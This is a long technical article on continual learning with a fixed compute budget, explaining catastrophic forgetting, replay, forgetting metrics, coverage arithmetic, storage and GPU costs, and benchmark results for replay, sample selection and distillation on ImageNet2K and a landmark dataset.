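# Continual learning under a fixed compute budget: the limits of replay and how to benchmark them

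## Continual learning, forgetting and replay

Continual learning is the training of one model on data that arrives over time, with the aim of learning the new data without losing what the model learned from the old. In machine learning, engineers usually collect a dataset, shuffle it, train a model on it and stop, but this approach does not suit many uses. For example, a photo-sharing service that screens uploads for hate speech receives new images every hour, and this year's images look different from those of five years ago. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that meets new objects and lacks the computing power to retrain on all its past data. Continual learning is also called incremental, lifelong or never-ending learning. Its ideas date from the 1990s, but most of the work on neural networks is much more recent.

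A network that trains only on new data gets worse at old data, often drastically. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is the main obstacle to continual learning. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored samples of earlier data into the current training.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. An image classifier takes in an image and puts out one score per class, and the highest score is its prediction. A loss function compares this output with the correct label and returns a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For each weight, the training program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. It then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

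new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The program does this for a batch of samples at a time, and each update is called an iteration. An iteration has a forward pass, which computes the predictions and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An epoch is one pass over the whole dataset. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of 1,000 samples and a batch size of 50, where an epoch takes 20 iterations. Image classifiers often train for many epochs, sometimes hundreds.

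Shuffling matters because when samples come in random order from a source that does not change, each batch roughly represents the whole dataset. A step that lowers the loss on the batch then tends to lower it on the rest of the data too. A stream does not provide samples this way, so a step that lowers the loss on its current batch may not lower it on other data.

### Why new data erases old, and what replay does about it

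Lesort's doctoral thesis on replay, *Continual Learning* (2020), gives a small stream of image classes as an example. In the first time step, the network receives pictures of black cats and white cats and learns to tell them apart. In the second, it receives only pictures of black dogs and white dogs. At the end, it should recognise all four classes.

During the second step every batch contains only dogs, so the loss measures only errors on dogs. The gradient changes every weight to reduce those errors, including the weights that cat recognition depended on, and the resulting errors on cats don't raise the loss. The cat scores are affected most directly, because no image in this step is a cat and lowering the cat scores on every image always lowers the loss. After enough iterations the network will label almost any cat as a dog.

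Protecting the old weights would not fully solve this, because the network must also learn to tell a white cat from a white dog, and the two never appear together in training. One family of methods penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier data. Lesort argues, with a proof, that such penalties give the network no training signal for distinguishing classes from different time steps.

Replay supplies that signal. Suppose the learner kept some cat pictures and fills each batch of 50 with 25 cats and 25 dogs. The loss now rises when the network gets cats wrong, so the gradient becomes a compromise between old and new data, and the network sees cats and dogs together. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes replay as an approximation of joint training on the data from all time steps. The approximation becomes exact if the learner keeps everything, draws its batches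 at random from the whole store and trains for as long as ordinary training would take. The last condition is the one that takes a lot of compute. Uniform replay, the baseline for most of the experiments below, draws at random from stored data and adds no further method.

### Three kinds of stream

How much a network forgets depends heavily on the order in which data arrives. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) uses three orders that cover most of the image experiments.

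In a class-incremental stream, each time step brings new classes, as in the cats and dogs example. This is the classical test, and it is harsh because old classes disappear entirely from the incoming data. A data-incremental stream is a random shuffle of samples from many classes, cut into portions. The portions are similar, so any forgetting mainly affects data the model learned before the stream began. A time-incremental stream orders samples by date, such as landmark photographs sorted by time stamp. Classes come and go gradually, some reappear, and no clear boundary separates the distributions. This stream is the closest of the three to what a deployed system would receive.

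Some older experiments made the class-incremental stream much easier by including with each test sample the step it came from. If the stream presents handwritten digits in pairs, a model that receives a test image marked as belonging to the third pair only has to choose between 4 and 5. Forgetting is usually slight in this "task-incremental" setting, so results from it are little evidence of how well a method works in the class-incremental setting.

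### Measuring forgetting and plasticity

Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier data after training on later data. Plasticity is the ability to learn new data well. Both can be read off a matrix of accuracies in which each row is a point in training and each column is a test set. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) used this kind of matrix to evaluate its method. The numbers here are invented.

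| Accuracy (%) | Test data of step 1 | Test data of step 2 | Test data of step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on step 1 | 90 | – | – |
| After training on step 2 | 70 | 88 | – |
| After training on step 3 | 55 | 72 | 86 |

Forgetting is the drop in accuracy from the diagonal to the bottom row. Accuracy on step 1 fell from 90 to 55, a loss of 35 points, and accuracy on step 2 fell from 88 to 72, a loss of 16, so the mean is 25.5 points. Many papers report the same quantity with the sign reversed, as a "backward transfer" of −25.5, but the version in Lesort's thesis averages the change over every entry below the diagonal, which gives −23.7 for this matrix. Forgetting figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition.

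The diagonal entries measure plasticity. Here they are 90, 88 and 86, with a mean of 88. A falling diagonal may mean that the network is losing its ability to learn or that the later data is harder. Training a fresh model on the data from the same step would help distinguish between these explanations.

Neither number means much alone, since a network that learns nothing and scores 10% in every cell has zero forgetting. Papers therefore usually report a combined score first. Li and colleagues use last accuracy, which is the mean of the bottom row (71 here), and average accuracy, which is the mean of all the row means (80 here).

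In class-incremental streams, the test on step 1 gets harder as classes accumulate because the model has more wrong answers to choose from. Some of the fall from 90 to 55 would therefore occur even in a model trained on all the data at once. Comparing against such a model separates this effect from forgetting. Date-ordered streams have a different problem. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) point out in *GDumb* that the usual definitions of forgetting assume sharp boundaries between steps and break down when classes mix. A coarser comparison still works for these streams, such as accuracy on data from before the stream against accuracy on the stream itself.

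### What researchers add to replay

Most replay methods add some component to uniform replay. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues broke about twenty published systems down into their components and found three main directions of work, all of which recur in the experiments on compute budgets.

Choosing which stored samples to replay can also take compute. A learner may select samples on which its loss is high, samples on which it is uncertain, or a set that covers the data well. Scoring takes a forward pass for every candidate, and scoring three candidates for each sample used takes as much compute as the training. Simpler rules, such as drawing equally from each class or favouring recent data, need no scoring and take almost no compute.

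Another method is distillation, which trains a model to match the outputs of another model, in this case its own earlier version. The earlier version's scores across all classes carry more information than a label alone, and matching them keeps the new model's behaviour close to the old model's. Distillation needs an extra forward pass through the old model for every batch, which adds about a third of the compute of an ordinary iteration if a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward one. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues count it as half an iteration, which is somewhat high by this estimate.

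The last direction is to correct the final layer, which turns internal features into class scores. Recently trained classes tend to have larger weights there, which biases predictions toward them. Some methods remove the influence of weight size, some leave absent classes out of the loss, and others rescale the scores after training. These corrections add almost no computation.

### The older convention: a small buffer and free training

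Researchers developed most of these components for benchmarks that limited storage but not training time, which was the dominant convention until about 2022. The learner received all the data of the current step but could carry only a small, fixed number of samples into later steps, typically a few hundred to a few thousand images. The stated reasons were the cost of storage and the privacy of past data. Lesort remarks in a thesis footnote that if all earlier examples fitted in memory, the problem would be of "scarce interest" to the field, because one could retrain from scratch. Lesort also advises limiting computation at every step, which these benchmarks did not do, and warns that retraining a large network can take weeks or months.

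Training time was either unlimited or unequal. In the "offline" version, a method could make any number of passes over the current step's data. The "online" version allowed each incoming sample only one use, unless it was in the buffer. This rule limits how often a method uses a sample, but not how much computation it does each time. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), the method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, follows the rule yet computes gradients for all previous tasks at every iteration. In a timing comparison by Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, GEM trained for 5,238 seconds, while plain training on the stream took 105 seconds and elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to important weights, took 250. Researchers were not measuring computation in a common unit, and the GEM paper, with a different set-up, had reported that GEM needed less computation than elastic weight consolidation.

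GDumb, short for "Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner", showed how little such benchmarks could demand. It works as follows:

1. As samples arrive, store them in the buffer, aiming for an equal number per class. When the buffer is full and an under-represented class needs room, delete a random sample from the largest class.
2. Do no training while the stream runs.
3. When someone asks for predictions, take a new, untrained network and train it on the buffer alone.

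GDumb hardly counts as continual learning, because its network carries nothing from one time step to the next and it ignores every sample that is no longer in the buffer. Yet on a class-incremental stream of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 61.3% accuracy with a buffer of 1,000 images. Plain replay reached 41.3%, GEM reached 17.5%, and a method that replays the stored samples most disturbed by the new data reached 47.6%. With 500 stored handwritten digits, GDumb scored 91.9% and the best competitor 87.6%.

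GDumb did not beat every method. On CIFAR-100, with 100 classes split into 20 steps and a buffer of 2,000 images, it ended at 24.1%, while BiC, which corrects the final layer, ended at 46.9%. That benchmark was offline, so BiC could make repeated passes over the full data of each step, while GDumb had only 20 images per class to learn from. In a task-incremental test, GDumb scored 60.3%, slightly below GEM and a variant of GEM that needs less compute, and well below a simple replay method that reached 68.5%. GDumb's results therefore show that a good score on many of the standard benchmarks was not evidence of continual learning, but they don't show that the older methods were worthless.

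GDumb's accuracy depends strongly on many passes over the buffer. In the paper's supplement, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania report that accuracy with 500 CIFAR-10 images rises from 28.4% after 8 passes to 39.9% after 64 and 47.5% after 512. At the main paper's batch size of 16, 8 passes take about 250 iterations and 512 take 16,000. Prabhu, with Hammoud and other colleagues, later called GDumb "degenerate but well-performing" and blamed the absence of a hard limit on computation per step.

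That diagnosis seems right but incomplete, because GDumb was also the fastest method in the timing comparison, at 60 seconds on a slower graphics card. The 60 seconds cover a single training run, and most of the benchmarks measured accuracy only once, at the end of the stream. A service that needs a working model after each of 20 steps would need 20 runs. Each run is short only because the buffer is tiny. A learner that keeps all its data and uses the same method would have to retrain from scratch on a larger dataset every time.

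In late 2025, Li and colleagues found that mainstream evaluations still commonly allow repeated passes over each step's data and count memory inconsistently.

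## Why a compute budget limits replay when everything is stored

In 2023, Prabhu and colleagues proposed reversing the older convention by letting the learner keep every sample it receives but fixing its compute budget at C iterations per time step. They call the result an implicit memory restriction, because the learner stores all the old data but cannot train on all of it.

### Coverage

Suppose n new samples arrive in each time step, so that the store holds nt samples after t steps. With a batch size of B, the learner processes CB samples per step. Its coverage is the ratio of the two:

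coverage = CB / (nt)

The numerator of this fraction is fixed and the denominator grows with every step, so coverage falls as 1/t. Doubling the budget doubles coverage at every step, but coverage still declines, taking twice as many steps to fall to any given level.

For example, if 10,000 samples arrive per step and the learner runs 200 iterations of 100 samples each, it processes 20,000 samples per step.

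| Time step | Samples stored | Coverage | Share of the store that random draws miss | Iterations for one full pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 14% | 100 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1.0 | 37% | 200 |
| 8 | 80,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 800 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 98% | 10,000 |

The fourth column differs from one minus coverage because random draws with replacement sometimes pick the same sample twice. A single draw misses a given sample with probability 1 − 1/(nt). All CB draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/(nt))^CB, which is very close to e^(−coverage). At a coverage of 0.25, this is 78%. A learner that shuffles the store and never repeats a sample within the step would miss 75%, so avoiding repeats helps little when coverage is low.

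If the learner starts with N₀ stored samples, coverage is CB/(N₀ + nt), which falls slowly at first. The ImageNet experiment in the next section starts this way, with a budget that allows training on roughly a quarter to a half of the stored data at each step.

Sampling uniformly from the whole store also misses most of the new data. At step 20 of the example, 10,000 new samples arrive, but they make up only a twentieth of the store and so receive about 1,000 of the 20,000 draws. The learner therefore misses about 90% of the new data in the step when it arrives. Prabhu and colleagues mention this shortcoming, and it is why some sampling rules favour recent data, which leaves fewer draws for old data.

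### The cost of replaying everything

A learner that insists on one full pass over the store at every step must process n samples in step 1, 2n in step 2, and so on. Over T steps, the total is

n(1 + 2 + … + T) = nT(T + 1)/2

Over 20 steps, full replay comes to 210n, against 20n for a learner that trains once on each new sample and never replays. Full replay takes 10.5 times as much compute over 20 steps and 50.5 times as much over 100. These figures assume one pass per step, which is a modest amount of training for an image classifier. In the replay experiments of his thesis, Lesort put no limit on computation and noted that computation grew at least linearly with the number of equal-sized tasks. If compute per step grows linearly, total compute grows quadratically.

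The compute for full replay grows quadratically only if the store keeps growing. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) estimates the compute for full replay over 2,500 tasks with ten classes each. By the formula, full replay should take about 1,250 times the compute of plain training on the stream, but the paper's sample counts give a factor of only 8.7. The learner would replay about 77 classes per task on average, which implies that the tasks drew repeatedly on a limited set of classes. A selective scheme that replayed classes far less often took 1.2 times the compute of plain training.

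### How rehearsal thins out

Now suppose the learner uses each new sample once and spends the rest of its budget on r random draws from older data. In the running example r is 10,000, half of the budget. At step t the older data amounts to n(t − 1) samples, so the learner draws any one of them r/(n(t − 1)) times on average. A sample that arrived at step s first counts as old at step s + 1. Adding up the steps from there to T gives its expected number of replays:

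(r/n) × (1/s + 1/(s + 1) + … + 1/(T − 1)) ≈ (r/n) ln(T/s)

When r equals n, the learner replays a sample from step 1 about 3.5 times on average by step 20. (The logarithm gives 3.0 because the approximation is least accurate for the earliest samples.) The learner replays a sample from step 10 about 0.7 times on average, so it has never replayed many of the samples from that step.

The number of times a sample is replayed keeps growing, but very slowly. The sample from step 1 gets its next three replays by about step 400, and three more by about step 8,000. Each additional replay requires about 2.7 times as many total steps. At step 100, the learner replays a given old sample about once in 100 steps. With 200 iterations per step, that means about 20,000 network updates between replays.

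The same formula appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards its actions bring and often replays its stored experience. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, prove upper and lower bounds on the expected number of times an item is replayed. Both bounds follow ln(N/t) for the item added at time t to a store that has reached N items. *Regularly Updated Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithm* (2020) calculates an example with a million steps and 128 draws per step. The learner replays the first batch of experience about 1,147 times, which matches 128 × ln(1,000,000/128), and almost never replays the last item.

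Both papers treat this as a problem of too much old data, because the network overfits to its earliest experience. This is compatible with the worry about forgetting, because the two problems concern different quantities. The network has trained on the oldest samples the most times in total, but it replays every stored sample less often as the store grows. Forgetting probably depends more on how often the network replays a sample, because it results from what the network has trained on since it last saw that sample.

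### What storage and training cost

The argument for limiting compute rather than storage is that compute costs far more. In an appendix, Prabhu and colleagues compare Google's cloud storage, at 2 cents per gigabyte per month, with a GPU, the type of processor used for training, at $3 an hour. CLEAR, a date-ordered image benchmark, takes up at most 1.2 GB. Storing it for a month costs about 2 cents, while one continual training run of 300,000 iterations costs about $100. The paper's introduction gives 6 cents for the storage instead, which lowers the ratio from 5,000 to 1 to about 1,700 to 1 but doesn't change the conclusion.

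The gap is far smaller for the ImageNet stream that the paper introduces. The appendix lists 400 GB of images at $10 a month and a complete run of 8,000 iterations at $35, so four months of storage would cost more than the training. Because storage is charged every month, the total bill for a steadily growing store also grows quadratically. Compute clearly costs more than storage when a run makes many passes over the data, or when each sample takes a lot of computation for its size.

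Text, for example, costs far less to store for a month than to train on once. A billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, take up roughly 4 GB, which costs about 8 cents a month to store. Training a billion-weight model on them once takes about 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. That is around 13 hours on an A100, a common data-centre GPU, at 40% of its peak speed. Even at the lowest current price listed below, this costs about $18, over 200 times the monthly storage bill.

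Cloud storage still costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, as it did in the 2023 comparison, based on the hourly rate in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*. GPU prices depend heavily on the provider. *Google Cloud GPU rental pricing*, a third-party list from June 2026, lists the A100 at $3.67 an hour, while Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, gives $1.35 at the smaller provider Massed Compute in October. The CLEAR run, which took about 33 GPU-hours, would now cost between $45 and $122, or roughly 2,000 to 5,000 times a month's storage.

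Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) estimated in *Same accuracy, twice as fast* that hard disks for ImageNet-21k, a dataset of about 1.1 terabytes, cost about 50 times less than training a large image model on it once. They assumed $11 per terabyte for storage and about $780 for 192 hours on an A100. The estimate is rough because the training time is that of a translation model, taken from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Hard disks and solid-state drives have since doubled in price because of demand from AI data centres, as Shanklin (2026) reports in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*. In *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, Kretzschmar (2026) reports buying a 20-terabyte disk for $249.99 in November 2024 and finding the same model on sale two years later for $549.99, or $27.50 per terabyte.

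At that price and the two A100 rates above, the ratio falls from about 50 to between 8 and 23. Fast storage can cost more than training. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* gives a price of $22,600 for a 30-terabyte solid-state drive, and the share of that drive that ImageNet-21k would fill costs more than the training run. But a drive lasts for years and serves many runs, so storage is still cheap compared with repeated training, though by a smaller margin than in 2023.

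### Redundant data and growing budgets

Low coverage need not cause forgetting. A network that trains on some of its cat pictures will usually recognise the others, and a random batch of a given size represents a store of ten million samples about as well as a store of ten thousand. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) cites evidence that a learner need not retrain fully on all past tasks whenever a new one arrives. Using CIFAR-100 with 70 old classes and 30 new ones, Verwimp and colleagues removed the 10% of old images that the earlier model had learned fastest and the 10% it had learned slowest or never, and accuracy barely changed.

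This is a serious objection, and the arithmetic alone cannot answer it. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "middle ground" in which the learner stores a large share of its past data but not necessarily all of it. Discarding a fifth of the old data raises coverage of the rest by only a quarter. A learner that keeps a fraction k of each step's data has a coverage of CB/(knt), which still falls as 1/t. The decline stops only if the useful part of the store stops growing, as happens when later data mostly repeats earlier data.

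Redundancy also protects common material better than rare material. At a coverage of 0.1, a class with 1,000 stored images gets about 100 draws per step, while a class with 20 images gets two on average and none in about one step out of seven. A fact that appears in only one document has no similar samples that could be replayed in its place. How much a learner loses at low coverage therefore depends on the data and the test, and has to be measured experimentally.

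Coverage stays constant if C grows in proportion to t, but the total then grows quadratically again. A budget that grows exponentially would eventually outgrow a store that grows linearly, but this can take a long time. If data arrives at a constant monthly rate and the number of iterations the budget allows doubles every two years, coverage falls for almost three years, to about 8% of its level in the first month, and takes 15 years from the start to return to that level. Recovery takes longer still if the monthly volume of data grows or the organisation moves to larger models that need more compute per iteration.

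### Small devices and privacy law

Some learners, such as sensors and cheap robots, really are short of storage. The older limit on stored samples makes sense for them, but compute should be limited too, since a device with little memory rarely has much processing power. The buffers in the standard benchmarks were tiny even for such devices, though. The appendix by Prabhu and colleagues lists buffers of 1 to 25 megabytes for the CIFAR datasets, while training a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on batches of 256 images takes 22 GB of memory. Hardware that can do such training can usually store far more than 25 megabytes. *Continual Learning: Applications and the Road Forward* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) examines several practical uses and concludes that compute matters in all of them, often more than memory capacity.

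Privacy is a stronger objection to storing everything, because company policies or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may require an organisation to delete personal data, often after a few months. Prabhu and colleagues reply that a small buffer does not comply with such a rule either, because it still holds some old samples, chosen by the learning algorithm rather than by the law or the person concerned. They add that deleting the stored samples is not enough, because a trained network retains information about its training data. They cite Haim and colleagues, who reconstructed many training images from a network's weights alone. On this view, real privacy would require the model to forget, whereas continual learning aims to prevent forgetting. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues note that if a ruling demands the removal of data, retraining from scratch may be the only workable way to comply,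 which would make continual learning pointless in that case.

The reply is a good objection to using a small buffer as a privacy measure, but it does not establish that an organisation may keep everything. If the law requires the learner to delete each sample after W steps, the store levels off at nW samples and coverage at CB/(nW). In the running example, a limit of six steps would hold coverage at 0.33. The compute budget then matters less, and the main cause of forgetting is that the learner cannot replay anything older than six steps. Deletions on individual request usually remove a small part of the store and leave coverage almost unchanged.

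### Continual learning as a problem of limited computation

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn the compute limit into a definition of the subject. An agent takes an action at every time step, receives an observation and computes a reward R, which measures how well it is doing. The goal is to maximise the long-run average reward, subject to a limit on computation per time step:

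average reward = lim inf (as T → ∞) of E[(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)/T]

E stands for the expected value. The lim inf takes the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, so the definition works even if the average keeps oscillating. In the special case of image classification, the action is a predicted label, the reward is 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise, and the average reward is the long-run accuracy on incoming data. The definition doesn't specify which computational resource is limited, since the bottleneck may be memory or communication between processors. In their analysis, Kumar and colleagues usually assume a fixed number of floating-point operations per step on a single processor.

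An agent with unlimited compute and memory could avoid both forgetting and loss of plasticity by retraining its network from scratch after every new sample, which would leave little to solve. The general form of the coverage argument is that an agent with a fixed compute budget, however large, cannot keep consulting its whole history at each step, because the history grows indefinitely.

The usual benchmarks test an agent on all classes seen so far, so forgetting any class lowers the score, even if that class never returns. Under the average-reward definition, forgetting something that never recurs doesn't lower the reward, and an agent that forgets something recurrent can still do well if it relearns quickly. Kumar and colleagues give the example of electricity prices that follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A network large enough for both patterns eventually stops learning,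 while one that is too small does best by relearning the current pattern every season, even though the patterns themselves stay the same.

One weakness is that the average reward ignores any finite period, so an agent that performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps can score as well as one that was good from the start. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this but suspect that it matters little in environments that keep changing, where slow learning permanently lowers the reward. Under this definition, low coverage is harmful only for data that will matter again, but uniform replay gives all data the same share of a shrinking budget, whether or not it will matter again.

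## Image classification with 400 iterations per step

Most of the additions to replay described earlier were developed on benchmarks with small buffers and no limit on training compute. In 2023, Prabhu and colleagues tested whether these additions still help when the learner keeps all its data and every method gets the same amount of compute. In over 1,500 GPU-hours of experiments, almost nothing beat simple replay. The reasons differ between methods, and some have little to do with compute.

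### The two datasets

ImageNet-1K is a standard collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Prabhu and colleagues added 1.2 million images from 1,000 other classes of the larger ImageNet-21K to make ImageNet2K. The learner starts with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet-1K and keeps ImageNet-1K in its store. The new images arrive in 20 time steps of 60,000, either in random order or class by class, with 50 new classes per step. Accuracy on the ImageNet-1K classes measures forgetting, and accuracy on the new classes measures plasticity.

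The other dataset is Continual Google Landmarks V2, which Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) assembled for *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*. It has 580,000 training photographs of 10,788 landmarks, about 54 per landmark, sorted by time stamp and split into 20 steps of 29,000. (One table in the budget paper misprints the size of this stream as 58,000.) The store starts empty, but the network again starts from ImageNet-1K weights. The only measure is accuracy on all landmarks seen so far, so a low score could come from forgetting or from failing to learn in the first place.

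### What the budget covers

Each iteration uses a batch of 1,500 images. The budget per step is 400 iterations (600,000 images) for ImageNet2K and 100 iterations (150,000 images) for the landmarks. The table gives the resulting coverage and the number of draws the newest images get under uniform replay.

| Step | ImageNet2K: images stored | Coverage | Draws from the newest 60,000 | Landmarks: images stored | Coverage | Draws from the newest 29,000 |
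|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260,000 | 0.48 | 28,600 | 29,000 | 5.17 | 150,000 |
| 5 | 1,500,000 | 0.40 | 24,000 | 145,000 | 1.03 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 1,800,000 | 0.33 | 20,000 | 290,000 | 0.52 | 15,000 |
| 20 | 2,400,000 | 0.25 | 15,000 | 580,000 | 0.26 | 7,500 |

Prabhu and colleagues chose the budgets so that the learner could train on 25–50% of its stored data at each step. On ImageNet2K, the share stays within this range throughout. On the landmarks, until step 5 the learner can process as many images as it has stored, and the share falls below 50% only after step 10, so the budget is tight for only half of the stream.

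Under this budget, uniform replay samples new images far less often than old ones. Over the whole stream, it draws each ImageNet-1K image an average of 6.8 times, each image from step 10 about 3.2 times, and each image from the last step 0.25 times. At step 20 of ImageNet2K, it draws about 15,000 times from the 60,000 newest images and misses 78% of them.

### Charging for extra work

Some methods do more work in each iteration than others, so giving every method the same number of iterations would favour the expensive ones. Prabhu and colleagues therefore give expensive methods fewer iterations. (The alternative in Ghunaim (2023), in *Real Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, is to charge slow methods by delay.)

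The calculation is based on a backward pass using twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a forward pass uses a third of an ordinary iteration's compute. For compute-intensive sample selection, the learner draws three random candidates for each image it will use, runs them all through the network, and trains on the best third. Each iteration then uses as much compute as 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2 ordinary iterations, so the method gets half as many: 200 for ImageNet2K and 50 for the landmarks. The table with the misprint lists 100 for the landmarks, but the text has 50, which agrees with the derivation.

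Distillation adds one forward pass to each iteration, so an iteration should take 4/3 of the usual compute. That leaves three quarters of the iterations, or 300 for ImageNet2K. Prabhu and colleagues allow only two thirds, or 267. They correctly state in their appendix that a forward pass takes half as much compute as a backward pass, but then count the extra forward pass as half of a whole iteration instead of a third. In their next calculation, for sample selection, they correctly count a forward pass as a third of an iteration.

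| Method | Compute per iteration | Iterations due | Iterations given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 1 | C | C |
| Costly sample selection | 2 | C/2 | C/2 |
| Distillation | 4/3 | 3C/4 | 2C/3 |
| Final-layer correction | about 1 | C | C |
| Training the last layer only | about 1/3 | 3C | 3C |

The two-to-one ratio is sound. Prabhu and colleagues took it from a post by Hobbhahn, who measured 13 image networks, including ResNet-50, and found ratios mostly near 2 after correcting for faults in the measuring software. Epoch AI, a research group, explains the ratio by counting multiplications. In the backward pass, every layer except the first needs one set to compute the gradients of its weights and another to pass the error to the previous layer.

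At the correct rate, 267 distillation iterations use only 356 of the 400 iterations' worth of compute, leaving 11% of the budget unused. Correcting the error would give the distillation runs an eighth more training. The error affects only the comparisons with distillation, but it affects all of them.

Later work sometimes errs in the opposite direction. In its experiments on learning facts, *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (2026) gives replay and distillation the same number of updates but, as noted in its appendix, not the same FLOPs, so distillation gets more compute.

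### Choosing what to replay

Prabhu and colleagues compared four sampling rules that need little compute. The model trained with first-in-first-out sampling, which uses only the current step's data, forgot ImageNet-1K completely. Uniform sampling, class-balanced sampling, and a rule that favours recent data performed about equally well. The main exception was the shuffled ImageNet2K stream, where class-balanced sampling beat uniform sampling by 2.5 points on average.

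The class sizes probably explain this. In the first step of the shuffled stream, each of the 1,000 new classes has about 60 images. Uniform sampling gives the new classes together 28,600 of the 600,000 draws, while balanced sampling gives them half, or 300,000. The advantage shrinks as the new classes gain images, and by step 20 the two rules are nearly the same. When classes arrive one after another, each arrives with all its images, so the rules hardly differ at any step.

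After this comparison, Prabhu and colleagues used class-balanced sampling in both their baseline, "Naive", and the methods they compared with it. The paper's abstract still describes the baseline as sampling uniformly. The difference matters on the shuffled stream, where balanced replay averages 55.9%, which puts uniform replay at about 53.4%. The best distillation result on that stream is 54.9%, so balanced replay beats every distillation method, but uniform replay probably does not.

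The three compute-intensive rules select images with high loss, images on which the network is uncertain, or images near the centres of k-means clusters. With half the iterations, all three did clearly worse than simple replay, and k-means was the best of them. The selection may be useless, or it may help too little to make up for halving the training.

Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, provide evidence on this, because they gave all selection rules the same number of updates and did not charge for scoring. These are their results for a smaller network, MobileNetV3, on 300 ImageNet classes with all data stored:

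| Selection rule | Final accuracy (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 72.3 | 0.30 |
| Class-balanced | 72.6 | 0.32 |
| k-means | 72.6 | 0.56 |
| Lowest confidence | 72.4 | 0.41 |
| Highest loss | 68.9 | 0.41 |
| MIR (samples most disturbed by new data) | 71.4 | 1.74 |
| ASER (samples scored with Shapley values) | 69.1 | 5.91 |
| GRASP | 73.7 | 0.33 |

Even when the compute used for selection isn't counted, k-means and low-confidence selection only match simple replay, so their poor results when it is counted probably come from the training iterations lost to selection. Selecting by high loss is harmful in itself, perhaps because it picks more odd or mislabelled images.

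MIR and ASER are among the 12 of 22 systems that Prabhu and colleagues marked as not applicable to their setting, either because they don't scale to large datasets or because they work only on class-incremental streams. The results above suggest that excluding these two methods didn't make the baseline look better than it is, since both lose to uniform replay while taking roughly 6 and 20 times as long.

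GRASP is an exception. It measures how far each stored image's internal features in the network are from the average for its class. It then trains on the most typical images first, followed by less typical ones, drawing equally from each class. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it reached 62.1% against 60.8% for balanced replay when the store held compressed features, and 63.9% against 56.2% when it held raw images. The 56.2% baseline had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across its three runs, so the smaller gain, with compressed features, is more reliable.

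GRASP shows that the right selection rule can help when the learner stores everything, but Harun and colleagues tested it with a looser budget. They trained on about 1.28 million images per session, as many as the whole dataset contains, so coverage never fell below 1. When they halved the number of updates in another test, GRASP's lead shrank from 1.6 points to 0.9. GRASP also recomputes its distances between sessions. If this takes a forward pass for each stored image, at step 20 of ImageNet2K it would use as much compute as training on 800,000 images, more than the entire budget of 600,000. Under a tight budget, the learner would have to update only some of the distances.

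### Distillation

Prabhu and colleagues tested four distillation losses, which differ in how they measure the mismatch between the old model's outputs and the new model's. All four did worse than balanced replay on all three streams. These are the average accuracies over the 20 steps for the leading distillation methods:

| Stream | Balanced replay (%) | With distillation (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
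| ImageNet2K, shuffled | 55.9 | 54.9 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet2K, class by class | 64.9 | 64.0 | 0.9 |
| Landmarks, by date | 35.7 | 26.4 | 9.3 |

Distillation did not reduce forgetting here, although that is its purpose. On the ImageNet-1K classes, balanced replay matched or slightly outperformed every distillation method.

The error in counting compute could matter for the first two rows. An eighth more training might well close a one-point gap, and a gap that small would be weak evidence anyway because the averages have no measure of variation between runs. A safer conclusion for ImageNet2K is that distillation has no clear benefit at equal compute. On the landmarks, raising the allowance from 67 iterations to 75 is unlikely to recover 9.3 points.

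Prabhu and colleagues argue that the gap is large because distillation needs more training than the budget allows. To support this, they varied the budget on the landmarks. Distillation with a squared-error loss finished 11.41 points behind balanced replay with 40 iterations per step, and 3.85 points behind with 400. At 400 iterations, the learner can process slightly more images per step than it has stored, even at the end of the stream. Replay also stayed ahead at 800 and 1,200 iterations. In their slides for the paper, Prabhu and colleagues note that with more compute the other methods converge with simple replay but don't overtake it.

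The quality of the old model may be another reason. On ImageNet2K, the first model that distillation imitates has already been trained on half of the classes. On the landmarks, the network starts with no training on the task, so for several steps distillation pulls it toward the outputs of a poor classifier. This would also make the gap shrink with a larger budget, because more training produces a better model to imitate. Giving both methods the same number of iterations would help separate the two explanations. If distillation still lost by a wide margin, the lack of training could not be the main cause.

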